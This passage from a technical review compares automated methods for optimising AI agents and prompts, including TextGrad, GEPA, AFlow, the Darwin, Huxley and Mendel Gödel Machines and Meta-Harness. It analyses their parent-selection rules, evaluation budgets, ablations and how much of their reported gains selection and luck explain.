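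Some check of this kind is necessary. In one example from *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single TextGrad update based on a failed question raised accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while an update based on a correctly answered question lowered it to 38.5%. Further rounds of correction without a check lengthened the prompt to over 1,000 tokens (word fragments), filling it with rules for hard cases that interfered with easy ones, and by the twelfth step accuracy was down to 73.2%. *STEVE* therefore writes feedback only on failures and tests each new prompt on 20 questions that the original prompt got right. The templates in agent symbolic learning partly guard against needless changes by letting the model reply that an output is satisfactory or leave a prompt unchanged.

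Feedback also becomes harder to use in long workflows. *TextGrad* passes back criticism that accumulates along the way, and *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes how this text can grow exponentially with the number of steps, until it exceeds what a model can read. Summarising it keeps it short but leaves the early steps with advice too vague to use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TextResNet*, attribute the weakness to feedback that mixes criticism of one step with context from others, which makes it unclear which step is at fault. Agent symbolic learning gives every step the original language loss as well as the next step's advice. This may help preserve detail, but the 2024 experiments did not test it on workflows of different lengths.

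### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) drops the chain of gradients. It runs the agent on a small batch of tasks, then shows a model the full record of one step, along with the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors. The model diagnoses the failures and rewrites that step's prompt in one go. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA runs it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. GEPA picks the next candidate to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation task, leaving out any that another candidate matches or beats on every task.

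GEPA's budget ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, where a rollout is one run of the agent on one task, including the scoring. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a model's weights using scores alone, at 24,000 rollouts. Averaged over six benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the original agent scored 45.2, GRPO 48.9 and GEPA 54.9. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, 38 to 32.

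GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, as TextGrad did. It had used 79 to 737 rollouts to produce feedback by the time it reached its best results. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) presents a variant that postpones full validation until it has generated all its candidates.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, and TextGrad raised it to 59.1. Better use of feedback is only one possible reason for GEPA's higher score. In a separate test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points with its usual rule for choosing which candidate to revise, but only 6.1 when it always revised the highest-scoring one. The written feedback was the same in both cases, so about half of the gain in that test depended on the choice of candidate.

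### Does written feedback carry more information than a score?

In theory, written feedback can carry far more information than a verdict of right or wrong. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyse a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each. If the feedback shows only whether the whole sequence is right, the difficulty grows as S to the power L. If it identifies the first mistake, the difficulty grows as S times L, and if it also gives the correction, as L. With ten options and five steps, these quantities are 100,000, 50 and 5. The proof assumes that the feedback is unbiased and that the learner can interpret it, but a language model's criticism may meet neither condition.

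Comparing GEPA with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because GEPA changes prompts and GRPO changes weights. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, which varies only the feedback given to a system built on GEPA. On one prompt-writing task, the system reached a given validation score after about 100 rollouts with detailed feedback and about 600 with a single overall score. The final test scores were 86.3 with detailed feedback and 82.5 with the overall score. The detailed feedback consisted of separate scores for different aspects of the answer, so the experiment shows the value of more specific feedback, but not of prose. On another task, writing programs for graphics processors, the detailed feedback included compiler errors. About 32% of the resulting programs ran at least 10% faster than the standard version, compared with 13% when the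 feedback was only scores.

Written feedback can also make results worse. *MoMHa* (2026), which searches over harnesses for a text-classification task, includes an ablation in which the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores plus a written summary, and 57.0% with full execution logs. According to the paper, this is probably because a summary hides which call caused the failure, while the logs show it. The result comes from one synthetic task, but it is evidence against any method that relies on a model's account of what happened. Agent symbolic learning gives each gradient call both kinds of information, the step's actual input and output as well as the written criticism.

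The most direct challenge comes from Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to improve a single prompt on science questions, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators. Each run had 30 training questions and ten updates. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones. This caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three datasets, whereas training a neural network on wrong answers would ruin it. Leaving the answers out reduced accuracy on the logic puzzles but not on the other two datasets.

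Melcer and colleagues' explanation is that the advice rarely depends on the particular question and mostly concerns format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping an answer short enough to avoid the length limit. A model can give such advice by reading the attempt, regardless of the answer key. When they trained for 100 steps on the same 30 questions, the prompt did not overfit to them. When they trained with wrong answers, the prompt did not learn those either.

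One of their best prompts for the logic puzzles worked because of false advice. A puzzle can have "unknown" as its correct answer, but the model gave that answer too often. In one run, a second model acting as critic wrongly judged that a puzzle with an undeterminable character had a full solution. The feedback turned this error into a general rule that the puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt instructed the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely. This false rule raised the score because the model's "unknown" answers were usually wrong. Feedback based on the real answers led to milder instructions, which the model often failed to follow.

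The study also compared the chain of gradient-like calls with a single request to rewrite the prompt based on the results. The chain did better on the logic puzzles when the program accepted every update without validation, but there was no significant difference in the other comparisons. This is consistent with GEPA's success using a single diagnosis, at least for agents with few steps.

On the logic puzzles and the arithmetic, prompts written from feedback beat prompts from a model that was asked to improve them without seeing any attempts, so these results do not show that feedback is useless. The experiments could also have missed moderate harm from wrong answers. They had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect with 30 runs per condition, but only a 12% chance with the five runs used for the validated versions.

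Melcer and colleagues changed a single prompt, not a workflow, so their finding may not extend to the pipeline optimiser. But it makes the cause of the 15-point gain on MATH less certain, because general advice to reason more carefully might have helped GPT-3.5 just as much. Repeating the MATH experiment with deliberately wrong answers would show how much the gain depended on the answer key.

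## How do later methods choose which design to change next?

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent reads the whole archive and chooses which designs to build on. This choice can matter a lot, since about half of the gain in one test of GEPA depended on the rule for picking the next candidate to revise. Most later methods arrange the archive as a tree, where each new design is the child of the design it modifies. They differ in how they pick the next parent, what they show the model that edits it, and how much they test each child.

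### AFlow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches a tree of workflows. Each workflow is a Python program, as in Meta Agent Search, but the model, its temperature and the output format stay fixed, so only the prompts and the control code can change. The meta agent also receives ready-made building blocks called operators, which, for example, review and revise an answer, combine several answers or test a program.

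AFlow starts its search from a blank workflow, a single model call without any special prompt. It sets aside 20% of the available tasks for validation, runs the blank workflow on them five times, and keeps the tasks whose scores vary a lot from run to run. Every later evaluation then runs on fewer tasks, but this selection may also discard hard tasks that the blank workflow always fails and a better workflow could solve.

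Each round then has four steps:

1. AFlow picks a parent from among the highest-scoring workflows and the blank one.
2. The meta agent makes one change to the parent, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt. It sees every earlier change to that parent, whether each one helped or hurt, and logs that set the workflow's answers beside the correct ones.
3. AFlow runs the child five times on the validation set and computes its average score.
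4. It adds the score to a list for the whole tree, and adds the change and its effect to the parent's record.

In the first step, workflow i has the probability

Pᵢ = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of workflows under consideration, sᵢ is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the highest score. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, and the second favours high scores. The constant λ sets the balance between them. At its value of 0.2, the workflows divide a fifth of the probability equally. The constant α, set to 0.4, determines how quickly the second term shrinks as the score falls.

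Suppose three workflows score 90%, 85% and 70%. With scores in percentage points, the rule picks them with probabilities of 77%, 16% and 7%. Nearly all of the weakest workflow's 7% comes from the equal share. If the same scores were written as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, the probabilities would be 34%, 34% and 32%, and the search would hardly favour good workflows.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call this a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. In the usual version, each new result also updates the value of every position above it in the tree, so a move gains value when it leads to good positions. In AFlow, a parent receives a record of which edits worked, but its score does not change with its children's results.

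In AFlow's search on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the record of edits includes some failures. In round 5, the meta agent added a review step that changed answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it added a step that rephrased each problem but put too much weight on discounts, and accuracy fell again. When AFlow returns to the same parent, the meta agent has a record of the edits that already failed there.

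The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the average score of the top workflows has not improved for a set number of rounds. One such search cost about $44, according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025). Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* that test scores soon level off while the cost keeps rising.

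With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta agent and GPT-4o mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3 on the test sets of six benchmarks. The best hand-designed method, a vote over five chain-of-thought answers, averaged 76.0. The gain was large on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where AFlow scored 83.4 and the best hand-designed method 73.6, but small on GSM8K, where the scores were 93.5 and 92.8. The workflow AFlow found for MBPP writes and runs tests, so part of the gain there probably comes from a tool that the prompting methods lack.

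In the same comparison, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2 after 30 iterations, below the 72.8 for a single direct call to the model. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues blame its search algorithm, which they consider too simple to find good workflows in so few attempts. This explanation is incomplete, because the method's archive normally starts with the five-answer vote, so even a search that found nothing new should have scored close to 76. The low score may be due as much to how this particular search ran as to the lack of a selection rule.

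In an ablation without the operators, AFlow still reached 93.1 on GSM8K, and the meta agent wrote its own step for combining several answers. No similar ablation tested the selection formula, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AFlow and Meta Agent Search, the meta agent itself never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead let a coding agent edit its own code. They reason that because editing an agent is a coding task, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

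The name refers to a theoretical machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* (2003). It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber proved that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorems place on formal proof.

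Nobody can supply such a proof for an agent built on a language model. Even a seemingly helpful change to a coding agent, such as adding a tool for running tests, can confuse the model if the tool was made for a different set-up. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore test the changed agent on a benchmark instead. They also don't require improvement, so a child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could rewrite those too.

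The search begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files and overwriting them whole. In each iteration, the program picks a parent agent and usually draws one of the tasks that agent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of that attempt and the hidden tests, then proposes one improvement that should help on any code repository. The parent makes this change to its own code.

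Testing happens in stages because most children are not worth evaluating in full. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python code repositories, every child first attempts 10 tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a child that solves more than 40% of its first 10 tasks moves on to a set of 50.

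The probability of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to the weight

w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here s is the agent's score as a fraction, and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the score is 50%. Dividing by 1 + c lowers the weight of agents that the search has already tried to improve.

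An agent that scores 30% and has no children has a weight of σ(−2) = 0.119. An agent that scores 50% and has four children has a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.100, so the weaker agent is more likely to be the next parent. If the stronger agent had no children, its weight would be 0.5, more than four times the weaker agent's. Every agent keeps some chance of selection, and the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

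After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout. Its new tools could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. The agent also made several attempts at each task and used a model to pick the best one.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the gain was about a third smaller on the wider set of tasks. The SWE-bench result has no such check, because the 50.0% comes from tasks that the search used to pick the winner.

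Moving the agents to new tasks gives better evidence. The agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot search made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. Changing the model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. The Polyglot agent, developed with o3-mini, gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two Claude models, or about three tasks out of 225. A difference this small could easily be chance, though Zhang, Hu and colleagues count it as generalisation too.

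They also ran the search with parts of the method removed or replaced:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, the search barely improved on the starting agent. That version cannot undo a bad edit, so it lacks selection as well as variety. Always editing the best agent restores only selection, yet recovers well over half of the difference on both benchmarks. The remaining difference of eight to ten points is the evidence for also editing weaker agents.

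In the version with a fixed editor, the starting agent makes every edit, which tests whether self-improvement matters. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that it does, because gains tapered off in this version. But fewer of its edits also produced a working agent, 32.5% compared with 51.3% in the full SWE-bench search, which left it with about 26 usable agents instead of 41. The full method may have outperformed the fixed-editor version partly because it had more agents to choose from, even if its successful edits were no better.

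Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the table look larger than ordinary variation. But the public logs contain only one run of each version without self-editing or an archive. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalyzed those logs and found no sign that edits were better at fixing the failure that prompted them than at fixing the parent's other failures.

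### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but a high score on coding tasks does not guarantee that an agent's edits will lead to better agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) used finished searches to compare the value a method had assigned to an agent with the score of that agent's best descendant. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA, an earlier self-editing coding agent.

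The Huxley-Gödel Machine values an agent by the results of its whole clade, a word the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the successes and failures of every agent in the clade and uses the totals to decide whether to edit the ancestor again.

In an invented example, agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its three children solved 4 of 10 each. Agent B solved 5 of 10, and its three children solved 7 of 10 each. A would get the higher Darwin weight, 0.183 against 0.125, because it has the higher score and both agents have three children. In the Huxley method, B looks like the better parent because its clade has 26 successes and 14 failures, while A's has 18 successes and 22 failures.

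The method does not simply take the clade with the highest success rate. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

and edits the agent with the highest draw. This procedure is called Thompson sampling. The Beta distribution describes which true success rates are plausible, given the results so far. With no results it is flat between 0 and 1, so an untested agent can easily produce a high draw. With many results it is narrow. In the example, A's draws come from Beta(19, 23), centred near 45%, and B's from Beta(27, 15), centred near 64%. A would beat B only about once in thirty draws. The full method multiplies both numbers in the brackets by a factor that grows as the budget runs out, which narrows the distributions and makes the search less adventurous towards the end.

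The Huxley method also separates testing from editing. The Darwin method tests every child as soon as it is created, and may use dozens of task runs on it even when an older agent is more promising. The Huxley method chooses which agent to test before each task run. It uses a similar random draw, but based only on each agent's own results, so agents that do well are tested more. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of agents, where N is the number of task runs so far. After 800 task runs, this rule allows about 55 agents. If each agent were tested on 60 tasks, 800 runs would cover only 13 agents.

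Wang, Piękos and colleagues connect the method to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a theorem. They define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Given this number, a search could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable, every edit uses the same amount of resources and proofs use none. The last condition removes the difficulty that made the original machine impractical. A real search also has to estimate the number, and it uses the average score of existing descendants, which is not the same as the score of the best future one.

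The average estimates the best descendant's score fairly well. The correlation between the two was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results counted for more. With equal weights, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. Wang, Piękos and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of the average, because otherwise it would have included the score it was meant to estimate.

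In the direct comparison, each method had 800 task runs and began with the same agent, which solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley method reached 56.7%, the Darwin method 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, though SICA kept running into errors after 360 task runs. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The Huxley method's lead over the Darwin method is about two tasks on each benchmark, too few to establish that it finds better agents, but it finished in less than half the Darwin method's computing time.

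A longer search provides firmer evidence that the method improves agents, though not that it beats rival methods. Using GPT-5 mini and 8,000 task runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the search raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks it had not used from a related set, SWE-bench Lite, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading hand-built agent running on the same model. The final agent matched the human design, but most of its performance came from the starting agent.

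### Comparing failures across lineages

The methods described so far give the editor evidence about one agent at a time. Darwin and Huxley usually show it a single failed attempt, even though the archive holds hundreds of others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep Huxley's rules for choosing agents and change what the editor sees. When the search decides to edit an agent, it chooses at random among whichever of these options the archive allows:

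- **Clonal mutation** shows one failed attempt, as before.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** shows the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and asks for a general fix to any weakness that recurs.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** shows attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches of the tree, at least one of which failed.

Suppose one agent changes a file and stops, while an agent from another branch makes the same change, runs the project's tests, sees an error and corrects it. Comparing the two logs shows that the first agent never checked its work, whereas someone reading only its log might think it had misunderstood the code. The first agent then adds a checking step to its own code, without copying any from the other agent. If both agents failed, the search edits the one from the more successful branch.

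These comparisons require tasks that several agents have tried. The method therefore keeps a pool of tasks that at least one agent has failed, and favours them when testing another agent. This makes shared tasks more common without adding task runs.

Liu, Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit of comparison with a simple model in which a task succeeds only if every part of the agent it depends on works. If a failed task depends on ten parts and one is broken, an editor picking a part at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only three parts with the first, the chance rises to one in three. In their simulations, the advantage disappeared when comparisons did not improve the editor's chance of a successful fix. The model shows how comparison could help, but experiments are needed to test whether a language model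 can use it that way.

The experiments used the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 task runs and 24 edits per search. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3%, the Huxley agent 73.3% and the Mendel agent 78.3%, a difference of three tasks between the two methods. The gap was much wider on the Polyglot subset, where the starting agent solved 50.8%, the Huxley agent 77.9% and the Mendel agent 93.2%. The Mendel agent also solved 93.3% of all 225 Polyglot tasks, and 96.9% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the original model.

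The Polyglot agents, with no further edits, then attempted tasks from two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger repositories, the starting agent solved 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, the scores were 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%. These results suggest that the Mendel search produced habits that are useful beyond Polyglot.

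The ablations are harder to interpret. Without reaction-norm mutation, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%, and without hybridization it fell to 74.6%. The second score is below the Huxley method's 77.9%, even though that method uses neither technique. This is more likely because searches vary by several points from run to run than because comparing one agent's failures across tasks does slight harm unless the search also compares agents. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited how many searches they could repeat.

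### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) drops the selection rule. Its meta agent is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The agent has access to a folder for every earlier harness, containing the source code, scores and full execution logs. It decides which folders to open, which harness to start from, and whether to make a small edit or write a new program. The surrounding software only has to check that each new harness runs, test it and store the results.

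One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, too many to fit into a prompt, so the meta agent searches the files with ordinary commands. Lee, Nair and colleagues estimate that earlier methods, including OPRO, TextGrad and GEPA, work with at most about 26,000 tokens per step. In the most demanding experiment, the meta agent read a median of 82 files per iteration and consulted more than 20 earlier harnesses. Lee, Nair and colleagues think this approach became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

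In the search on Terminal-Bench 2, the first two harnesses changed both the control code and the prompt, and both scored worse than the starting point. The meta agent identified the prompt change they shared, which would have been impossible from the scores alone, and tested the code changes without it. After further setbacks, it switched to adding information without altering what already worked, and this produced the best harness of the search.

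The first experiment tested text classification tasks such as predicting criminal charges from a case description. The harness selects which labelled examples to store and which to show the model. The search ran for 20 iterations and produced two new harnesses in each. The selected harness averaged 48.6% on the test tasks of three datasets. The best hand-designed harness, ACE, averaged 40.9% and put more than four times as much text into the prompt. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE. On nine datasets that the search had not used, the new harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

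In the second experiment, the harness looked up solved problems to help a model with olympiad mathematics. The search produced 109 harnesses and tested them on 250 problems. On 200 new problems, the selected harness raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1% without lookup. The paper describes all five models as held-out, but one of them had run the harnesses during the search. Simpler lookup methods produced most of the same gain; retrieving five similar problems with a standard method added 4.0 points.

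On Terminal-Bench 2, the best harness solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-built harnesses from which the search began. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so these are validation scores. Lee, Nair and colleagues say reusing tasks this way is standard practice for the benchmark, and they checked the code for hints about particular tasks. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues separated search tasks from test tasks on this benchmark, they found no average gain from a similar method.

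An ablation on text classification varied what the meta agent could read:

| Available to the meta agent | Median harness (%) | Best harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0 | 56.7 |

These scores are inflated because they come from the search tasks, but the rows can still be compared fairly. The median harness from the search with logs beat the best harness from either of the other searches. Summaries were not an adequate substitute for the logs, which agrees with the similar ablation in *MoMHa*.

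Lee, Nair and colleagues compared several methods using the same model and the same number of evaluations. In the simplest, the model wrote every harness independently from the starting one, without choosing a parent. Its best harness scored 44.2%. OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of programs, reached 43.3%, GEPA 40.2%, and TTT-Discover, which uses an explicit formula for choosing what to build on, 45.6%. Elaborate rules for choosing a parent therefore improved on the simplest method by at most 1.4 points, while Meta-Harness, with its access to the logs, improved on it by 12.5. On this task at least, what the meta agent could read mattered far more than which design it was told to edit.

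### What each method spends an evaluation on

| Method | What gets tested | On how many tasks | Size of a published search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Every new workflow | All validation tasks, five times | 20 rounds |
| Darwin | Every new agent | 10, then 60, then 200 if it does well | 80 new agents |
| Huxley | Any agent in the tree, with good ones favoured | One at a time | 800 task runs |
| Mendel | Any agent in the tree, with good ones favoured | One at a time, often one that another agent failed | 200 task runs |
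| Meta-Harness | Every new harness that runs | All search tasks | 109 harnesses on 250 problems |

AFlow runs each workflow five times. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues argue that this gives the meta agent more accurate feedback, so it needs fewer rounds. But 20 rounds on 200 validation tasks would take 20,000 runs if AFlow didn't trim the set.

The Darwin method scores most agents roughly and runs more tasks only for those near the top. The score of an agent that truly solves half of all tasks has a standard error of about 16 points on 10 tasks, 6 points on 60 and 4 points on 200. Ten tasks are therefore enough to detect a broken agent, but not to tell whether an agent is better than its parent. If half of the 80 children pass the first stage, the first two stages take about 2,800 task runs.

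The Huxley method can work with even fewer runs per agent because it pools the results of relatives, but this gives a single excellent agent in a poor family little credit as a parent. The Mendel method reuses each task run as evidence for later comparisons. Meta-Harness does the same with its logs, and its mathematics search took at least 27,250 attempts at problems. These cannot be compared one for one with the 200 attempts in the Mendel search, because repairing a code repository takes many more model calls than answering a question.

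*MESH-Harness* (Shang, Huo and colleagues, October 2026) brought back an explicit rule, but used it to choose what to test. It divides a harness into slots, such as retrieval or error recovery, and keeps ten interchangeable versions of the part in each slot. Even four slots would allow 10,000 combinations, far too many to run. A simple statistical model predicts each combination's score from the results so far and adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain. The search then runs only the combination with the highest total. From time to time, a language model reads the logs and writes new versions of parts that seem to be at fault.

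With 40 evaluations for each method, MESH-Harness beat Meta-Harness by 5.7 points on text classification, 7.0 on mathematics, 2.0 on programming and 5.0 on simulated science experiments. The selection rule may not account for the whole difference, because Meta-Harness started from hand-built harnesses and MESH-Harness from machine-written parts. MESH-Harness did improve on its own first combination of parts by 5.6 to 7.8 points. On the science experiments, its score rose from 51.9 to 58.1, compared with 55.5 for a standard hand-built agent.

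## Do more iterations produce better agents?

The best score found so far can only rise or stay level, because a search keeps its earlier designs. It can rise for three reasons. The meta agent may learn from earlier designs and write better ones. The meta agent may learn nothing, but its designs vary in quality and the search selects the best. Or the designs may all be equally good, and one eventually scores higher by luck.

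Learning and selection both produce a better agent, but luck only raises the score. A search can select in one step, by picking the best of many independent designs, or in repeated steps, by editing a good design, keeping the best result and editing that in turn. In either case, the meta agent does not need to understand why a design worked.

Selection and luck can raise the best score even if the meta agent learns nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose the seed agent solves 50% of all tasks, and the true scores of new designs vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Testing a design on 200 tasks adds a random error of about 3.5 points. On average, the best of 10 designs will then score about 8 points above the seed, and the best of 40 about 11.5 points above. Only 4.6 and 6.5 of those points are real improvement, and the rest comes from luck in testing. As more designs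 are tested, the best score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as it might if the meta agent were learning.

Real searches can look much like this. *Parthenon Law* (2026) presents a self-revising agent for legal work and includes a search on ten hard tasks. Scores swung by several points between adjacent steps and never settled. The program kept a change only if it beat the best result so far, and the best score rose steadily from 45.3% to 55.8%.

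Luck can also carry over from one iteration to the next. In the loop that *RRSI* (2026) describes, the highest-scoring candidate becomes the next starting point, even if its score was due to luck. To distinguish the effects of learning from those of selection, researchers have to change the meta agent's input, or at least know that chance determined that input.

### Searching without a memory

El and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search for 30 iterations under each of three conditions. The meta agent received every earlier design, only the seven seed agents, or the seven designs with the best validation scores so far. The table gives the winning agents' scores on separate test questions, with the spread over three searches.

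| Benchmark | Best seed agent | Sees all designs | Sees only seeds | Sees best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 3.2 | 72.6 ± 7.8 | 73.2 ± 5.1 |
| MGSM | 38.4 ± 2.8 | 41.2 ± 4.8 | 51.8 ± 7.6 | 53.5 ± 2.0 |
| MMLU | 62.8 ± 2.3 | 66.2 ± 4.2 | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 65.8 ± 3.3 |
| GPQA | 30.0 ± 2.4 | 29.7 ± 2.7 | 31.3 ± 0.0 | 28.5 ± 3.1 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

A meta agent that sees only the seeds can't learn from one iteration to the next, so its 30 designs are independent attempts that could have been written at the same time. It still beat the best seed by 6.9 points on average, so selection alone can produce a gain of this size.

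The evidence that the full archive does harm is weaker than it looks from the averages. Nearly three quarters of the gap between searches that see all designs and searches that see only the seeds comes from MGSM. The gap there is 10.6 points, but with three searches per condition, its standard error is about 5. On the other three benchmarks, the gap averages 1.3 points.

The 15 best designs from each search are better evidence than the winners alone. They averaged 44.0% on the validation questions when the meta agent saw all earlier designs, 51.2% when it saw only the seeds, and 53.1% when it saw the best seven. The full archive lowered the general quality of the designs, so bad luck with a few winners can't be the whole explanation. El and colleagues did not test why, but the growing prompt may fill up with poor designs that the meta agent then imitates.

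El and colleagues conclude that seeing the best seven designs improves the search. It worked better than seeing the full archive, but on test questions it did no better than seeing only the seeds. In all three conditions, the winner's average score was 3 to 5 points lower on the test questions than on the validation questions. Luck probably accounts for much of that drop, though the test questions may also have been harder.

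The choice of history also affected how much the designs differed from one another. El and colleagues measured how much the agents overlapped in the questions they answered correctly. Designs based on the best seven were generally the most alike, and those based on the full archive were the least alike. This measure can make weak agents look more different than they are, because agents that rarely succeed have few successes in common. They acknowledge this bias and found similar trends with a second measure.

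They also measured the share of questions that at least one of the 90 agents from three searches answered correctly. It averaged 95.9% with only seeds, 94.4% with the best seven and 94.2% with the full archive. The results on MMLU and GPQA mean little, since 90 random guesses at a multiple-choice question would almost certainly include the right answer. MGSM requires a number, which is harder to guess, and its shares were 95.3%, 93.0% and 89.1%. Independent attempts, which used only the seeds, answered the widest range of questions and also had the best average test score, though the differences are small.

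### Do edits repair the failures behind them?

The Darwin Gödel Machine usually gives its editor one task, drawn at random from those the parent failed. Because the draw is random, we can test whether the failure shapes the edit by checking whether the child solves that task more often than the other tasks its parent failed.

The reanalysis by He applied this test to 145 edits from six public runs. Twelve edits fixed the failure that prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for the parent's other failures, a difference that could be due to chance. The test had about a 90% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the chosen tasks, so it could have missed a smaller one.

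The edits may still have been useful despite this result, because an edit that helps equally with every failure would also show no advantage. The search called for general improvements, and the coding agent that implemented them never received the failed task. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent replace a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. That change would help almost any coding agent.

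Even so, the average edit achieved little. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The mean gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2, which He estimates would be about 6.4 without measurement noise. Individual edits thus changed the score considerably, but lowered it almost as often as they raised it.

Selection can turn such edits into steady progress. If their true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about one edit in six raises the score by at least 6.4 points. Five of those in a single line of descent would add 32 points, slightly more than the whole search gained. He simulated the SWE-bench runs on this assumption, using the Darwin method's own rules for choosing parents and admitting children to the archive:

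| Version of the search | Simulated best score, median | Range of 90% of simulations | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

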